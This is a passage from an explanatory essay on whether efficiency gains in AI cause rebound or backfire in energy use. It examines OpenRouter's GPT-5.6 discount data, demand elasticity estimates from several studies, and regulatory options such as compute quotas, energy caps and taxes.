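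For mixture experiments, the main problem is that the 2025 study covers only final training runs. If a developer saved 1,000 GPU hours on its mixture search and added them to the final run, total use would stay the same, but the study would record an increase. If the developer used those hours to train more proxy models instead, the study would not count them.

In a 2025 paper on the Jevons paradox in the environmental debate about AI, Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argued more broadly that efficiency gains in AI can cause direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound, according to the summary in *Expert Assessment*. They link the strength of these effects to commercial pressures on the AI industry, and warn that efficiency can make harmful practices cheaper and more productive.

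*Expert Assessment* defines rebound as an efficiency gain that raises consumption and so worsens the environmental impact. Economists call that backfire. Examples of rebound in the economists' sense do not by themselves show that efficiency is counterproductive.

Patterson and colleagues made the 88-fold correction to a 2019 estimate led by Strubell, but the disagreement is less personal than that might suggest. They thank her for suggestions on their first paper, including one to examine recent large language models.

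### The GPT-5.6 discounts

AI companies charge businesses and software developers by the token, and some change their prices often, so researchers can measure how demand responds. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of competing models, reported on one such price change in the summer of 2026.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers a promotion that halved OpenRouter's prices for two OpenAI models, Luna (the smallest in the GPT-5.6 family) and Terra (the middle one), from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, which brought the combined discounts to 90% and 60%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives Luna's new list price as 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

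The table compares average daily use during the promotion with the preceding 19 days. The last two rows are calculated from the combined discounts.

| | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Combined discount from 30 July | 90% | 60% |
| Tokens used | 13.8 times | 5.6 times |
| Customer spending | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Implied elasticity | 1.14 | 1.88 |

For Luna, the price fell to a tenth and use rose 13.8-fold, so the elasticity is

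$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 13.8}{\ln 10} = 1.14$$

Both models were only half price for the first three days. Allowing for this raises the estimates slightly, to about 1.20 for Luna and 1.94 for Terra.

The estimates may still be too high because OpenAI launched the models on 9 July, so the comparison period includes their first weeks, when use of a new model normally grows even at a constant price. OpenRouter used Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, as a control because its price did not change. Sol's use rose by 11%, and dividing by that growth lowers Luna's elasticity from 1.14 to 1.09. Sol is an imperfect control, however, because some of its customers may have switched to the discounted models.

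Use after the promotion is harder to explain as a simple response to price. When the half-price offer ended, Luna and Terra doubled in price on OpenRouter, though they remained cheaper than at launch. Over the next six days, customers used 38% more Luna and Terra tokens per day than during the promotion. Some of the original increase may therefore have come from growing interest in the models, regardless of price. Only about a third of the customers who had tried them during the promotion were still using them, so the growth must have come largely from heavy users.

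### One model and the whole market

The elasticity for one model overstates the elasticity for the market because customers can switch between models. A customer who moves from a rival's model to Luna adds tokens to Luna's total but may not use more tokens overall. If every company cut its prices by 90% at once, customers would have much less reason to switch.

If only a fifth of Luna's additional tokens were new use and the rest replaced tokens from other models, the new use alone would have raised demand 3.6-fold for a 90% price cut, an elasticity of 0.55. If the whole market responded that way, spending would fall.

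Luna and Terra's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. According to OpenRouter, about three-quarters of that gain came from rival companies' models and the rest from other OpenAI models. But shares always add up to 100%, so some models would have lost share even if every additional Luna token had been new use. Rival companies' models processed slightly more tokens during the promotion, though their use might have grown faster without it.

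*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used many smaller price changes. Several companies often host the same model, so the team compared how many tokens each sold as their prices changed from day to day. The elasticity was just above 1 for a single model from a single host. Because customers can easily switch hosts, the team concluded that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to operate across the whole market in the short run.

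The same team found that the price of models about as capable as GPT-4 had fallen roughly 1,000-fold in two years, while the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed fairly constant in 2025. Customers had moved to better models as they became available. A developer who uses the savings from an efficient mixture search to train a better model makes a similar choice.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a thesis at New York University's Stern School of Business, estimated demand from 27 weeks of data up to February 2026. Individual models' prices barely changed in that period, so Lisk combined each company's models into three groups: flagship, balanced and value. The average price elasticity of demand for these groups was −0.78, meaning that demand falls as price rises.

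That estimate depends on Lisk's assumption that the market is twice the use observed on OpenRouter. If the market is only 1.5 times observed use, the elasticity becomes 1.10, which is on the other side of the threshold for rising spending. A group's average price can also fall because its customers choose cheaper models, even if no model changes its price. Lisk used statistical corrections for this, but considers the results on switching more reliable. When one group's price rose, customers switched far more readily between open models, or between proprietary ones, than from one kind to the other.

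### Flat spending in November 2026

OpenRouter later published figures for all paid use on its platform. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), token use rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, while spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price per token fell 83%. In the latest four weeks, token use was 39% higher than in the preceding four, but spending did not grow.

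| Estimate | What it covers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, Luna promotion | One model | 1.14 |
| OpenRouter, Terra promotion | One model | 1.88 |
| Demirer and colleagues | One model from one host | Just above 1 |
| Lisk | One company's models in one group | 0.78 |
| EconoTimes, second quarter of 2026 | All paid use on OpenRouter | 5.5 |
| EconoTimes, third quarter | All paid use on OpenRouter | 1.6 |
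| EconoTimes, fourth quarter to 16 November | All paid use on OpenRouter | 1.2 |

The platform-wide figures are higher than most single-product figures, although switching between products should make them lower. They probably include growth that price cuts did not cause, such as growth from new customers, better models and the spread of AI agents. The figure may have fallen from 5.5 to 1.2 because some of these sources slowed, rather than because customers became less sensitive to price.

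OpenRouter's latest elasticity figure was slightly above 1, the value at which spending stays flat when prices change, although Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero.

Spending was flat on OpenRouter but rose among businesses on Ramp, a corporate payments company. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that these businesses' token use rose 11.1-fold while their spending rose 4.7-fold. Those figures imply that the average price fell by 58%, although Tunguz gives 43%. OpenRouter's figures exclude subscriptions and tokens bought directly from AI companies, so its flat spending may not apply to the whole industry.

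### Why falling prices reveal little about energy

The July promotion combined an efficiency gain with an additional half-price discount, which did not reduce the energy needed for each token. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* presents the list-price cuts as passing efficiency gains on to customers. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its engineers used Sol to find calculations that its software could do in advance, do in parallel or avoid. But OpenAI was also under pressure from rivals and cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios.

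The price therefore does not reveal how Luna's energy use changed. The table shows several possibilities for the 13.8-fold rise in tokens.

| Fall in energy per token | Luna's total energy use |
|---|---|
| None | 13.8 times |
| 50% | 6.9 times |
| 80% | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 1.4 times |

Even the first row would not count as backfire, because it involves no efficiency gain. The change in industry energy use would also depend on how much energy Luna's customers would have used with other models. If they moved from larger models to Luna, total energy use could have fallen.

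Energy use can rise while spending stays flat. OpenRouter's customers bought 39% more tokens without spending more, so the average price per token fell by 28%. If energy per token stayed the same, energy use rose by 39%. Energy use stayed level only if energy per token also fell by 28%.

Token prices could have fallen because customers chose smaller models, which take less energy to run, or because AI companies accepted lower profits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's effective price fell by 38% and Anthropic's by 22% between 1 August and early September, as the two companies competed for customers.

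Most commentators on token prices ask whether AI companies will earn back what they spend on data centres. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, argues that cheaper tokens alone won't raise revenue, because prices are falling about as fast as use is growing. But Jevons was interested in the tons of coal that Britain burned, and an industry's revenue is a poor substitute for that. Dubach notes that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years earlier. Even with flat revenue from those tokens, the energy Google uses to process them would have stayed level only if energy per token had fallen by 99.7%.

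### Token customers and research laboratories

Demand for tokens is only weak evidence about demand for mixture experiments. Many kinds of business buy tokens, and a lower price can attract new customers with new uses. Few developers train large language models, and they run mixture experiments for one purpose, so their demand probably has less room to grow unless they keep dividing their data more finely.

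OpenRouter's customers can buy more tokens as soon as the price falls, but researchers at AI developers are also limited by their own time and, on a busy cluster, by the wait for chips.

If a new mixture method needs less compute, researchers may use it in place of older methods, just as OpenRouter's customers used Luna in place of other models. Counting only experiments with the new method would then overstate the growth in testing. The laboratory's total GPU hours are a better measure, as the whole market's tokens are a better measure than Luna's alone.

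Lower token prices can also lead to more experiments directly, because they make the AI agents that run experiments cheaper to use. If lower prices also bring in more customers, AI companies have more reason to improve their models, which requires more research.

OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 to 1.2 within a year, so an elasticity from one period may not predict the next, even in the same market. None of the values in the table can simply replace ε in a calculation about mixture experiments.

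### Efficient practice, reporting and caps

Patterson and colleagues want developers to use efficient models and chips in data centres with clean electricity. They repeat their call for researchers to publish energy use and emissions, and ask data centre operators to publish their PUE, share of carbon-free energy and emissions per megawatt-hour at each location. They expect published figures to encourage competition on efficiency as well as on model quality. These measures would lower the energy per task but would not limit how many tasks a developer runs.

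Morand and colleagues also support reporting, but argue that efficiency and cleaner electricity are not enough. They want researchers to consider environmental impact when evaluating models and planning new work. Their proposed standard table includes the type and number of chips, the training time, the utilisation and the data centre's location. It covers only the final training run, so researchers would need to add entries for development before they could use it to detect a rebound in mixture experiments.

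*Expert Assessment* calls for regulation that changes incentives so that efficiency gains reduce total resource use. One option is a compute quota, which limits how much computing each developer may use. Another is a cap on energy or emissions, which limits the total for a whole group, whose members may be able to trade their allowances.

Suppose the laboratory that needed 10 GPU hours for each of its 100 experiments now needs only one GPU hour for each, and has an elasticity of 1.3. Its total use would double from 1,000 GPU hours to 2,000. A quota of 1,000 GPU hours would prevent the increase but still allow 1,000 experiments, ten times as many as before. To secure the full saving, a regulator would have to learn that the new method existed and then lower the quota to 100 GPU hours.

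The unit used to set a limit would affect what developers do. A quota in GPU hours would encourage them to buy faster chips, even if these used more electricity per hour. A limit on operations would give them no reason to choose chips that use less energy. An energy cap would encourage them to use efficient chips, and an emissions cap would also encourage them to use clean electricity. Neither cap would directly limit the emissions or metal use from manufacturing more hardware elsewhere.

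A narrow limit would be easy to avoid. If it covered only mixture experiments, a laboratory could use the freed chips for other research or a longer final run. If it covered only one company, a cloud provider could rent the chips to another. If it covered only one country, developers could train their models abroad. A cap on emissions from all electricity generation in a region would cover every data centre there without requiring a regulator to inspect experiments, but it would raise electricity prices for households and other industries if AI companies competed with them for a limited supply.

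A tax could discourage additional experiments without setting a fixed limit. At a rent of $2 per GPU hour, each experiment in the example originally cost $20 and now costs $2. Keeping the cost at $20 would require a tax of $18 per GPU hour. If the same tax applied to all computing, it would make the final training run ten times as expensive, even though the new method made only the mixture search more efficient.
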